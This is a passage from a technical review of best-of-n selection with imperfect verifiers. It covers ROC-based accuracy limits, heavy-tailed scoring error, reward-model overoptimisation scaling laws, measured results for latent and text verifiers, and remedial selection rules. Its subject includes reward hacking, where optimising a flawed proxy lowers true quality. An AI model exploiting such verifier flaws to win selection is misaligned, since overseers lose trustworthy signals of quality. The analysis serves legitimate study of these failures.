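Accuracy doesn't have to collapse just because a verifier makes mistakes. Consider three verifiers for the same generator, which is right 30% of the time:

- The tied verifier gives the 1% of false positives exactly the same score as the correct solutions, and the program breaks ties at random.
- The noisy-top verifier ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, except that the top 1% of its scores go to a random sample of all solutions, 30% of them correct.
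- The fooled verifier is the one in the worked example, with the false positives alone at the top.

| Verifier | AUROC | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 64 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 99.3% | 30% | 94% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Noisy top | 99.0% | 30% | 91% | 67% | 35% | 30% |
| Fooled | 98.6% | 30% | 88% | 53% | 8% | 0% |

The three AUROCs are within a percentage point of each other, but as n grows, the accuracies approach 97%, 30% and zero. Each limit is the share of correct solutions at the very top of the score range, as the earlier result from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* predicts. If this share is above the generator's own accuracy (the base rate), best-of-n accuracy levels off above the base rate. If the two are equal, the benefit of selection eventually disappears, and if the share is lower, selection eventually lowers accuracy below the base rate.

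Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, connect this limit to the ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC. To draw the curve for one problem, start with a threshold so high that no solution passes, and lower it gradually. At each point, plot the share T of correct solutions that pass against the share F of wrong solutions that pass. The curve begins at the origin, where the threshold is strictest, and ends where everything passes. If p is the generator's accuracy, best-of-n is correct with probability

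1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Here ψ(F) is the share of all solutions that score below the threshold. For a wrong solution at that threshold to win, the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹. The integral adds this up over all wrong solutions. For the fooled verifier, it gives 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ, as before.

With two candidates, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC. Within-problem AUROC therefore determines best-of-2 accuracy exactly, which for the fooled verifier is 50.4%. With more candidates, the shape of the curve matters as well as its area. As n grows, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ becomes negligible except where ψ is close to 1, which is near the origin. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, accuracy approaches

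sp / (sp + 1 − p).

The slope is the share of correct solutions that pass the strictest thresholds divided by the share of wrong solutions that pass them. It is 70 for the tied verifier, 1 for the noisy-top verifier and 0 for the fooled verifier, which gives the three limits in the table. If some correct solutions score above every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy approaches 100%.

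The shape of the curve also shows whether accuracy can fall as n grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that it never does if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope only decreases from left to right. With a concave curve, a higher score never makes a solution less likely to be correct. Overoptimisation on a right-or-wrong task can therefore happen only if some band of high scores contains a smaller share of correct solutions than a band below it.

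### Why small n doesn't predict large n

Accuracy at small n and accuracy at large n depend on distant parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues formalize this in a theorem. For any verifier whose accuracy has a limit below 100% as n grows, and any maximum n at which it has been tested, there are two other verifiers whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the first's over the whole tested range, one with a limit of zero and the other with a limit of 100%.

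If one solution in 100,000 is a false positive that outscores everything else, it lowers best-of-64 accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a test. At n = 1,000,000, such a solution is selected almost every time, so accuracy falls to nearly zero. This collapse is impossible if the ROC curve is known to be concave, but small-n results still can't show how high accuracy will get as n grows.

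The theorem describes only what is possible, and a false positive that matters only at a million candidates has no effect if selection stops at a hundred. But differences between verifiers can appear early. On one GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues found that several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged.

These results each concern a single problem, while papers report averages over many. Suppose the verifier behaves like the tied one on four problems in five and like the fooled one on the rest. Average accuracy is then 93% at n = 10, 88% at n = 64 and 77% at n = 1,024. This moderate decline combines slightly better results on most problems with complete failure on one in five. A similar split could also produce a flat average.

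### The tails of the scoring error

In these examples, solutions fall into a few groups. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores that vary continuously. They write the proxy score U as the true quality V plus an error X:

U = V + X.

A candidate can get a very high score because it is very good or because the scorer's error is very large. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, eᵗˣ · Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Otherwise the error is light-tailed, like a normally distributed error.

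Kwa and colleagues consider a rule that keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, and ask what happens as the threshold rises. This is close to raising n, since the winner comes from roughly the top 1/n. They prove two results, both of which assume that the error is independent of quality:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the average for all outputs. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.
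- If the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit.

For a task with right and wrong answers, let V be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and let the score be V plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5. A score of 2 is then about 400 times as likely for a correct solution as for a wrong one, and a score of 3 is about 22,000 times as likely. Because higher scores are stronger evidence of correctness, the accuracy of the top-scoring solution approaches 100% as n grows.

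Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, with a probability density proportional to 1/x⁴ for errors x of 1 or more. A score of 2 is 16 times as likely for a correct solution as for a wrong one, but a score of 11 is only 1.5 times as likely and a score of 101 only 1.04 times. If 30% of all solutions are correct, 87% of those scoring 2 are correct, but only 39% of those scoring 11 and 31% of those scoring 101. The highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which correct and wrong solutions are equally likely to have.

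In an intermediate case, the density of large errors is proportional to e⁻²ˣ. A high score is then always e², or about 7.4, times as likely for a correct solution as for an incorrect one, and accuracy levels off at 76%.

None of these errors can push accuracy below the base rate, because they are independent of quality. Every solution has the same chance of a large boost, and correct solutions still start one point ahead. Selection can do harm only if the error depends on quality, so that wrong solutions get large boosts more often than correct ones do. The false positives in the worked example are an extreme case of this.

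Dependence between error and quality can also make selection fail when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier makes errors only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with variance 4. Very high scores then nearly always come from that range, so strict selection returns middling outputs rather than the best ones. The paper says the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 0, but with these distributions it approaches 1, the top of the range. If the errors instead affected only outputs with quality between −2 and −1, the average would approach −1, well below that of unselected outputs.

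A common way to handle extreme scores is to squash them into a fixed range, for example by converting them to probabilities. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart when the score is a training target. Squashing doesn't help best-of-n, because the same candidate still ranks first. The tails therefore matter for best-of-n only in how the scores of correct and wrong solutions compare at the top.

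Kwa and colleagues also examined two text-based reward models. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They took this as a sign of light-tailed errors, although they could observe only the scores, not the errors. Since similar reward models had shown overoptimisation in earlier work, they suggest that dependence between error and quality caused it.

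### The fitted curve

That earlier work is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who made overoptimisation into something researchers could measure. Judging thousands of outputs by hand would have been too expensive, so they let one reward model, the gold model, stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models on its labels, used these as proxies for selection and training, and tracked the gold score. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

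R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

with the score measured from its starting value. It rises in proportion to d at first, reaches its maximum at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow. If such a curve peaks at n = 16, it returns to its starting value at about n = 4,200.

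The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the curve for sizes in between. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for the amount of training data.

The formula is a fit to experimental results and has not been proved. For models trained by reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different form, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied that form to other training methods and found that a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data may not be enough to distinguish such curves. In the worked example, accuracy peaks at n = 10 and is back at its starting value by n = 120, a much steeper fall than the best-of-n formula allows.

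### What average error can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what can be proved if we know only the verifier's average error. Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the verifier's score and the true quality over the generator's ordinary outputs. Let R be the highest possible quality, and let C measure how rare good outputs are. If the ideal is to return a random correct solution and 30% of solutions are correct, C is 1/0.3, or 3.3. For large enough n, the shortfall from the ideal is at most a constant times

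R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n · ε²).

The first term falls as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among the winners can be up to n times the overall mean squared error.

If correct solutions in the worked example score 1, plainly wrong ones score 0, and false positives score slightly above 1, then ε² is about 0.01. Without the constant, the second term is 0.4 at n = 16 and reaches 1 at n = 100, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. The actual loss from false positives at n = 16 is only 15 percentage points, so the bound is loose. To keep the second term at 0.1 for n = 1,024, ε² would have to be about 0.00001.

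Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the loss, because a rising upper limit doesn't prove that the loss itself rises. For any n and any ε up to 1/4, there is some combination of generator, verifier and true quality for which the loss is at least about √(n · ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. In these cases, the verifier's errors fall on outputs that are too rare to affect the average error much but common enough to appear among n candidates.

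Best-of-n provably degrades at large n in this worst-case sense, and the bad case can differ for each n. The tied verifier's accuracy never falls, though its ε² is almost the same as the fooled verifier's. Someone who knows only the average error can't tell which of the two they have, so they have no guarantee once n is much above 1/ε². Huang and colleagues propose a different selection rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

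### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as selection pressure increases, the average true quality changes direction at most once. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They use this theorem to justify searching for a single best n.

The theorem places technical conditions on how selection reweights the outputs, and best-of-n satisfies them. It also assumes that scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that no two outputs tie. For best-of-n, assuming uniform scores loses no generality, because replacing every score by its rank doesn't change which output is selected. True quality can be any bounded, nonnegative function.

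That last condition is too loose. Take the worked example again, but let one solution in 10,000 be correct and score even higher than the false positives, with the other correct solutions reduced to 29.99% to make room. Accuracy is then

(1 − 0.9999ⁿ) + (0.9899ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ).

Accuracy rises to 88% at n = 10, falls to about 5% near n = 500, then climbs to 63% at n = 10,000 and almost 100% at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. A safer version of the claim is that accuracy can change direction no more often than the share of correct solutions does as we move up the ranking. In the original worked example, this share goes from none to all and back to none, so accuracy changes direction once. The theorem's conclusion holds when the ranking has only one good region and one bad region above it, which may cover many practical cases.

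Declines in true quality are common, but an imperfect proxy is not enough to produce one. Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but it also allows true quality to rise steadily. Wahi gives the simplest example of a flawed score that never causes a decline, which is the true quality plus a constant, because adding a constant leaves the order unchanged. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised proxies in small simulated environments where they could calculate the true reward exactly. As they optimised a proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

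### What a latent verifier changes

Most of these results hold for any verifier, whether it scores text or hidden states. The limit on the KL divergence, the ROC formula and the guarantee from average error depend only on the scores and on which candidates are good, and Huang and colleagues explicitly allow a reward model derived from the generator itself. The exception is the curve of Gao and colleagues, which they fitted to reward models that read text. They found that its constants depend on the reward model's size, but size means something different for a latent verifier, whose 270,000 parameters may use hidden states computed by billions of parameters in the generator.

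A latent verifier can therefore do better or worse than a text verifier only by ranking different solutions at the top. It usually learns from the generator's own solutions, so training lowers its error on the distribution it will later judge. This helps because false positives depend on the generator as well as the verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that the share of wrong programs passing a standard set of coding tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Upgrading the generator can thus make a fixed verifier less reliable, but a latent verifier normally needs retraining at that point anyway.

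However, the training data contains few examples of the rare false positives that turn up at large n. Li and Zhu's verifier for GSM8K was trained on 32,000 solutions. A kind of false positive that occurs in 1 in 1,000 solutions would appear there about 32 times, perhaps often enough for the verifier to learn it, but one that occurs in 1 in 100,000 would probably not appear at all.

The usual training losses also put no special weight on the top of the ranking. For example, Li and Zhu's pairwise loss is a smooth substitute for within-problem AUROC, which is exactly the right target for best-of-2 but becomes less relevant as n grows.

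Averaging many predictions, as LiLaVe does, reduces independent errors and so makes extreme scores rarer, but it doesn't remove an error that all the predictions share. Averaging can also create false positives. TrajSelector averages step scores, so a solution with 39 steps at 0.95 and one fatal step at 0.05 scores 0.93 and beats a correct solution whose steps all score 0.90.

CLUE might be safer at large n than a weighted sum such as SWIFT's because it gives higher scores to typical solutions, while a weighted sum gives higher scores to extreme ones. But CLUE would still fail on wrong solutions that look typical, and the papers on the two methods don't compare them on their top-ranked solutions.

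Shared misconceptions are the most worrying case because they make false positives common instead of rare. In the round-trip example, a quarter of the solutions were correct. If the verifier scores wrong solutions the same as correct ones, best-of-n is right 25% of the time for any n. If it scores them higher, best-of-n is right only when every candidate is correct, which has probability 0.25ⁿ. Accuracy then falls from 25% at n = 1 to about 6% at n = 2 and 0.4% at n = 4.

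Latent verifiers also increase selection pressure because they take less compute to run. A user with enough compute to judge only 16 candidates with a text verifier might judge 256 with a latent one, if generating that many is feasible. In the worked example, this increase would lower accuracy from 85% to 8% even if the two verifiers made exactly the same mistakes. Testing for this in practice requires examining the winners at the n people intend to use. For example, sampling 256 solutions to each of 500 problems yields 128,000 scored solutions but only 500 best-of-256 winners.

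## What has been measured as n grows

No published test of best-of-n selection with a latent verifier appears to go beyond 64 candidates. Within that range, accuracy mostly rises or levels off as n grows. The evidence on larger n comes from verifiers that read text, and some of those get worse as n grows.

### Latent verifiers up to 64 candidates

The least favourable result for best-of-n came at fairly small n. Piotrowski and colleagues drew 1 to 16 solutions per problem from Llama 3.1 8B and compared best-of-n, majority voting and majority voting weighted by LiLaVe's scores on four benchmarks. The weighted vote did best throughout, with its largest lead on MATH. At larger n, best-of-n did worse than even the plain vote. They suggest that false positives explain best-of-n's weaker results.

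That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Voting also improves with n, so best-of-n can fall behind while its own accuracy is still rising. Adding LiLaVe's scores to the vote helped, which shows that they contain useful information and that taking the top score is a poor way to use it. Piotrowski and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 256 samples, but in those LiLaVe scored a single solution, and if the score was low, the generator wrote more solutions for an ordinary vote.

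Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT at n = 4, 16 and 64. Each table entry gives the three accuracies, in percent, in that order.

| Dataset | Ministral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.8, 61.6, 62.8 | 55.4, 59.4, 62.6 | 49.8, 54.6, 53.6 |
| GSM8K | 89.8, 93.2, 93.4 | 90.6, 89.6, 90.6 | 80.0, 86.4, 87.6 |
| AQuA-RAT | 75.2, 75.8, 78.0 | 69.6, 77.0, 77.0 | 61.0, 70.4, 70.8 |
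| Code comprehension | 74.6, 82.4, 85.4 | 74.0, 84.0, 85.0 | 36.8, 57.6, 65.6 |
| HellaSwag | 83.4, 88.0, 88.2 | 78.0, 82.4, 83.2 | 71.0, 75.8, 77.4 |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on average, and going from 16 to 64 raised it by another 1.5. Between 16 and 64, accuracy rose in 13 of the 15 combinations and stayed the same in one. It fell only for MATH with Llama-3.2-3B, by one percentage point, or five questions out of 500.

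The fall seems to recur when the training changes. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT with four other loss functions, and on the same combination three of those versions also lost accuracy between n = 16 and n = 64, while the fourth stayed level. But all five versions probably chose among the same candidates, so the repeated fall may come from chance in that one set. The largest gain on MATH, SWIFT's 3.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B, is equally uncertain, because the change under the other losses ranges from −1.0 to +1.4 points. The average over all datasets and generators is more reliable than any single entry, and it rises steadily with n.

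Yu and colleagues tested TrajSelector at more values of n. The table shows how many of their 260 competition problems each method solved with Qwen3-8B.

| n | Random choice | Majority vote | EurusPRM (text) | TrajSelector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 111 | 111 | 121 | 131 |
| 10 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 124 | 148 |
| 16 | 104 | 122 | 122 | 130 | 161 |
| 32 | 104 | 124 | 127 | 137 | 168 |
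| 48 | 102 | 130 | 130 | 143 | 171 |
| 64 | 107 | 144 | 136 | 150 | 183 |

TrajSelector improves with each increase in n, which is the best evidence that a latent verifier can keep benefiting from more candidates. However, its lead over voting shrinks from 16 problems at n = 10 to 13 at n = 32 and n = 48, and to 6 at n = 64.

The last row also shows slightly odd jumps on BeyondAIME, the largest of the six benchmarks. Voting solved 25 problems at n = 16, 32 and 48, then 35 at n = 64. The oracle count was 46 at n = 32 and 48, then 55, and even random choice rose from 19 to 25. Sixteen extra candidates are unlikely to explain all three increases, so the run at n = 64 may have used a fresh set of solutions. If so, some of TrajSelector's final gain came from a sample with more correct solutions rather than from a larger n.

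HSRM's accuracy changes little as n grows. Li and Zhu report most of their results at n = 8, but they also raised n to 64 for four Qwen3 generators on GSM8K and MATH-500. Average accuracy over the eight generator-benchmark combinations rose from 87.5% to 88.3%. No combination gained more than 1.2 points or ended below its starting value.

Li and Zhu suggest that many of the candidate sets were already close to the oracle ceiling. This is plausible for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K, where accuracy was about 96% at every n. It's less convincing for Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 75.3% to 76.5%. The eightfold increase in candidates may have added correct solutions for many more problems, which HSRM then failed to pick. Li and Zhu don't report the ceiling for these larger sets, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

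Some verifiers may level off early because part of what they detect is simple. Kirin had a probe choose among four answers to each logic question. On the 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right one 34 times, against an expected 23 for random choice. A selector with no access to hidden states chose a right one 35 times, using only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether the answer had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit. Rejecting unfinished answers helps a lot when one or two of four candidates are unfinished, but it adds no further gain once the set contains plenty of finished answers.

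### Text reward models on SWIFT's candidates

Guo and colleagues ran their text-based reward models on the same tests, so SWIFT's curve can be compared with theirs. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 15 combinations above. The last column gives the number of combinations in which accuracy rose, stayed level or fell between n = 16 and n = 64.

| Verifier | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Rose / level / fell |
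|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 69.8% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 13 / 1 / 1 |
| Fine-tuned Eurus | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 7 / 1 / 7 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.2% | 14 / 0 / 1 |
| RLHFlow-8B | 61.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 11 / 0 / 4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 61.8% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 8 / 0 / 7 |
| EurusRM-7B | 60.4% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 10 / 0 / 5 |
| Starling-7B | 57.3% | 58.7% | 58.4% | 5 / 2 / 8 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 59.4% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 3 / 2 / 10 |

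In some cases, accuracy fell steeply as n grew. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, selecting solutions with Math-Shepherd gave 54.8% accuracy at n = 4, then 49.8% and 43.4% as n increased, while a single random solution was right 53.0% of the time. With Ministral-8B on AQuA-RAT, accuracy using EurusRM-7B fell from 48.4% at n = 4 to 34.6% and then 27.2%. A random solution there was right 56.6% of the time, so selecting with this verifier was worse than choosing at random even at n = 4.

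SWIFT's stability may come from matched training rather than from the hidden states, because SWIFT was trained on the same generator's solutions to the same kind of question. Eurus no longer collapsed once it was fine-tuned on matched data too. On AQuA-RAT with Ministral-8B, it scored 71.2%, 71.8% and 71.0%, and its accuracy at n = 64 was 44 points higher than before fine-tuning.

The answer format may explain why a small amount of matched training helped so much. The AQuA-RAT prompt included a warning that an answer would count as wrong unless it ended with a boxed letter. A reward model trained on other data hasn't been trained to penalize a good derivation for lacking the box, but one trained on these labels would soon learn to. This is a guess, because Guo and colleagues don't examine the failed selections.

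Even with matched training, the fine-tuned Eurus lost accuracy between n = 16 and n = 64 in seven combinations. On MATH and AQuA-RAT, its accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points over that step, while SWIFT's rose by 1.0. SWIFT's use of hidden states might explain the difference. The light fine-tuning might equally have left some of the original Eurus model's faults in place, whereas SWIFT was trained from scratch.

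Skywork's results weaken the case for either explanation. The model takes text as input and was trained on 80,000 general preference pairs rather than on these generators' solutions. Its accuracy still rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, and by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.5 for SWIFT. Skywork started lower and so had more room to improve, but a verifier can evidently keep improving up to n = 64 without hidden states or matched training. SWIFT's clearest advantage in these tests is its higher accuracy at each n, rather than a larger gain as n grows.

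### Hundreds and thousands of candidates

A test with only 64 candidates may be too small to show that accuracy falls at larger n. The accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier began to fall only after about 400 candidates, so a test that stopped at 64 would have shown only gains. Accuracy fell even though the verifier had been trained on solutions from the same generator whose candidates it ranked.

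Much larger tests now exist for text reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used a public collection with 10,000 solutions per problem, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They scored the solutions with six highly ranked reward models, then simulated best-of-n by drawing n solutions from each pool 1,000 times. The oracle's accuracy climbed quickly with n, but the reward models' accuracy often climbed more slowly, levelled off or fell.

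The scores themselves suggest why. Correct solutions had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong solutions often varied more. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. The more variable group therefore catches up eventually, even from a lower mean. Yano and colleagues estimate that this happens near

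n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) solutions.

Suppose the scores of correct solutions have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong solutions have mean 0. Then n* is about 3,000 if the wrong solutions' standard deviation is 1.5, but about 7 if it is 2. So a modest difference in spread, which hardly affects the ranking of typical pairs, can change the point where selection goes wrong from thousands of candidates to a handful. The formula only roughly predicts where accuracy peaks, and it assumes that scores remain normally distributed far into the tail.

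The amount of training data also seems to matter. Khalaf and colleagues trained text reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 examples, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and used another reward model as the standard of true quality. Declines in true quality were more apparent with less training data and with corrupted labels. In some cases, quality fell from the first increase in n. This is a reason for concern about latent verifiers, which often learn from small samples, such as LiLaVe's 5,000 solutions per benchmark. However, their scorers have far fewer parameters to fit, so the result may not carry over to them.

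### A robot with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose which errors their verifier would make, which language-model experiments usually can't do. The verifier is a physics simulator that predicts what a robot arm's movements would do. It is not a latent-space verifier and has no access to the hidden states of the model that proposes the movements. The study is useful here because the same simulator without the errors shows how good each selected movement really was.

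In this case, the generator used camera images and a written instruction to propose n short sequences of movements at each decision, with n between 1 and 75. The simulator predicted the next five control steps for each sequence and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The simulated robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated for up to 200 steps. The tests covered 60 cases, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand, with ten runs of each.

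Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the verifier's predictions. One added random noise to predicted object positions, typically about 10 centimetres in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table gives the results over all 60 cases at n = 75. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without violating any constraint. The soft rule picks a candidate at random, favouring high scores, and the table shows its best setting for each error.

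| Verifier | Safe completion, top score | Runs with a violation, top score | Safe completion, soft rule | Runs with a violation, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% | | |
| Exact simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% | | |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Weak response | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Strong response | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than a single proposal, but the errors removed much of the benefit, especially for safety. With noisy positions, almost no benefit remained. The selected movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 but scored only 0.020 in the exact simulator.

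Some large declines do not show in the averages. In one group of tasks near a person, with the arm responding too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and the share of runs with a violation rose from 10% to 18%. With noisy positions, success at handing over a soda can fell from five runs out of ten at n = 5 to one out of ten at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that steep declines can occur but not how common they are. When they increased the number of runs per case to 18, safe completion in the first example fell again, from 77% to 64%.

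Their most informative analysis is of unsafe choices that the verifier failed to recognise. For 40 of the cases, they took the decisions from the noisy-position runs at n = 75, where they had saved every candidate, and applied a cautious rule to the first n candidates in each decision. The rule discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and chose the one with the best progress score from the rest, so any unsafe choice was one the verifier had scored as safe. The number of these choices rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75.

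These events are rare, since 400 runs contain at most 16,000 decisions. Part of the increase may also come from decisions where the rule made no choice at n = 5. There were 268 of these, because no candidate appeared safe. At n = 75 the rule always found an apparently safe candidate, but these may be the situations where a truly safe movement was hardest to find. Unsafe choices there would still be a drawback of searching more widely, but they would not have replaced good choices. Missed unsafe choices also rose under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 with the weak response and from 16 to 42 with the strong one.

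Filtering on predicted safety can't remove these choices, because they have already passed the filter. The soft rule recovered some of the lost performance, most clearly when the arm's response was wrong. These gains call for some caution, because the best setting differed between errors and Khattar and colleagues identified it on the same 60 cases. Two of the soft-rule results exceed the exact simulator's 49.8% safe completion, which undoing the verifier's errors can't fully explain. Sampling noise is about three points either way, and even an exact score is an imperfect guide to finishing the task when it looks only five steps ahead.

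Changing the weights on safety and progress to suit each kind of error reversed the decline in the group of tasks near a person. On 57 held-out cases, the change helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly and did harm when the arm responded too weakly.

### A test for latent verifiers at large n

The missing test would measure a latent verifier at n in the hundreds and thousands. It could take little compute, because the solutions already exist. The collection that Yano and colleagues used includes solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights are public, so anyone could recompute the hidden states. Doing this for 100 problems with 10,000 solutions of about 300 tokens each would mean processing 300 million tokens, which would probably take one high-end GPU a few hours. A verifier like SWIFT would not require storing the states.

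At least three verifiers should score the same solutions: a latent verifier trained on Llama's solutions to other problems, a text verifier fully fine-tuned on the same training solutions and labels, and a strong text model without matched training, such as Skywork. Comparing them with a plain majority vote and the generator's token probabilities would show whether any of the three is worth using.

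The pool also makes random draws unnecessary. Rank all M solutions to a problem by score, with r = 1 for the highest. If n of them are drawn at random without replacement, the solution at rank r wins with probability

C(M − r, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up this probability over the correct solutions gives the exact best-of-n accuracy for that pool. With M = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the winner comes from the top 30 solutions about 96% of the time. Someone could therefore read most of the solutions that matter, to check whether the apparent false positives are real mistakes or errors in the labels, and whether some of the "correct" winners reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

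Results for individual problems would matter more than the average, especially on problems where the generator keeps giving the same wrong answer, because the blind-spot test depends on them. If the latent verifier and the matched text verifier both collapse on those problems, at similar n and on similar solutions, the cause is more likely the labels they share, and changing the verifier's input wouldn't fix it.

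## Selection rules that limit the damage

Someone with a flawed verifier and no better alternative can still change how its scores are used to select a candidate. Most of the remedies below make a single false positive less likely to be selected, without retraining the verifier.

The calculations reuse the earlier example, in which 30% of the generator's solutions are correct, 69% are plainly wrong and 1% are false positives. Some of the rules depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the example now gives plainly wrong solutions a score of 0, correct ones 0.9 and false positives 1. As before, best-of-n picks a correct solution 88% of the time at n = 10, 53% at n = 64 and 8% at n = 256.

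### Choosing or randomising n

The simplest change is to stop at the right n. Khalaf and colleagues find it with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1, and estimates the average true quality q(u) at each rank. Best-of-n returns rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the quality stops improving where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

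∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the example, q is 1 for ranks between 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere, and the solution is n = 10.

The true scores can come from an answer key, or from a judge that is too expensive to run on every candidate. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration, but a new generator or a new kind of problem could move the peak. The sample must also be large enough to include false positives. A sample of 200 labelled solutions to the example problem has a 13% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then give no stopping point. If false positives made up 0.1% of solutions, that chance would be 82%. Calibration problems for a latent verifier should also be absent from its training data, because its scores on its training solutions would overstate its accuracy.

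Using a single n for all problems is also a compromise. Some problems may have no false positives and benefit from hundreds of candidates, while others get worse results beyond ten. Huang and colleagues point out that finding the n at which more candidates start to hurt may be impossible in practice for each prompt.

Best-of-Poisson, also from Khalaf and colleagues, makes n random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-n with the result. In the example its accuracy is

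0.99e^(−0.01μ) − 0.69e^(−0.31μ),

which is 86% with an average of ten candidates and 53% with an average of 64. Randomising n therefore gives no protection of its own here.

The advantage of Best-of-Poisson is theoretical. For any given average proxy score, one distribution reaches that score with the smallest KL divergence from the generator, but sampling from it directly is infeasible for a language model. When scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that minimum. Its parameter μ can also take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number. But KL divergence doesn't measure harm, and μ needs the same calibration as n.

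### Softening the maximum

Soft best-of-n keeps all n candidates and picks one at random, favouring high scores. Candidate i wins with probability

e^(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/T),

where rᵢ is its score and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as T grows it becomes a random choice. Readers who go to the papers should know that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) writes the temperature as λ, while Khalaf and colleagues use λ for its inverse, so λ → 0 has opposite meanings in the two.

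Suppose 256 candidates for the example problem include 77 correct solutions, 176 plainly wrong ones and three false positives. Best-of-n always returns a false positive. With T = 0.1, each false positive gets 2.7 times the weight of a correct solution, but there are so many more correct solutions that the rule returns one 90% of the time.

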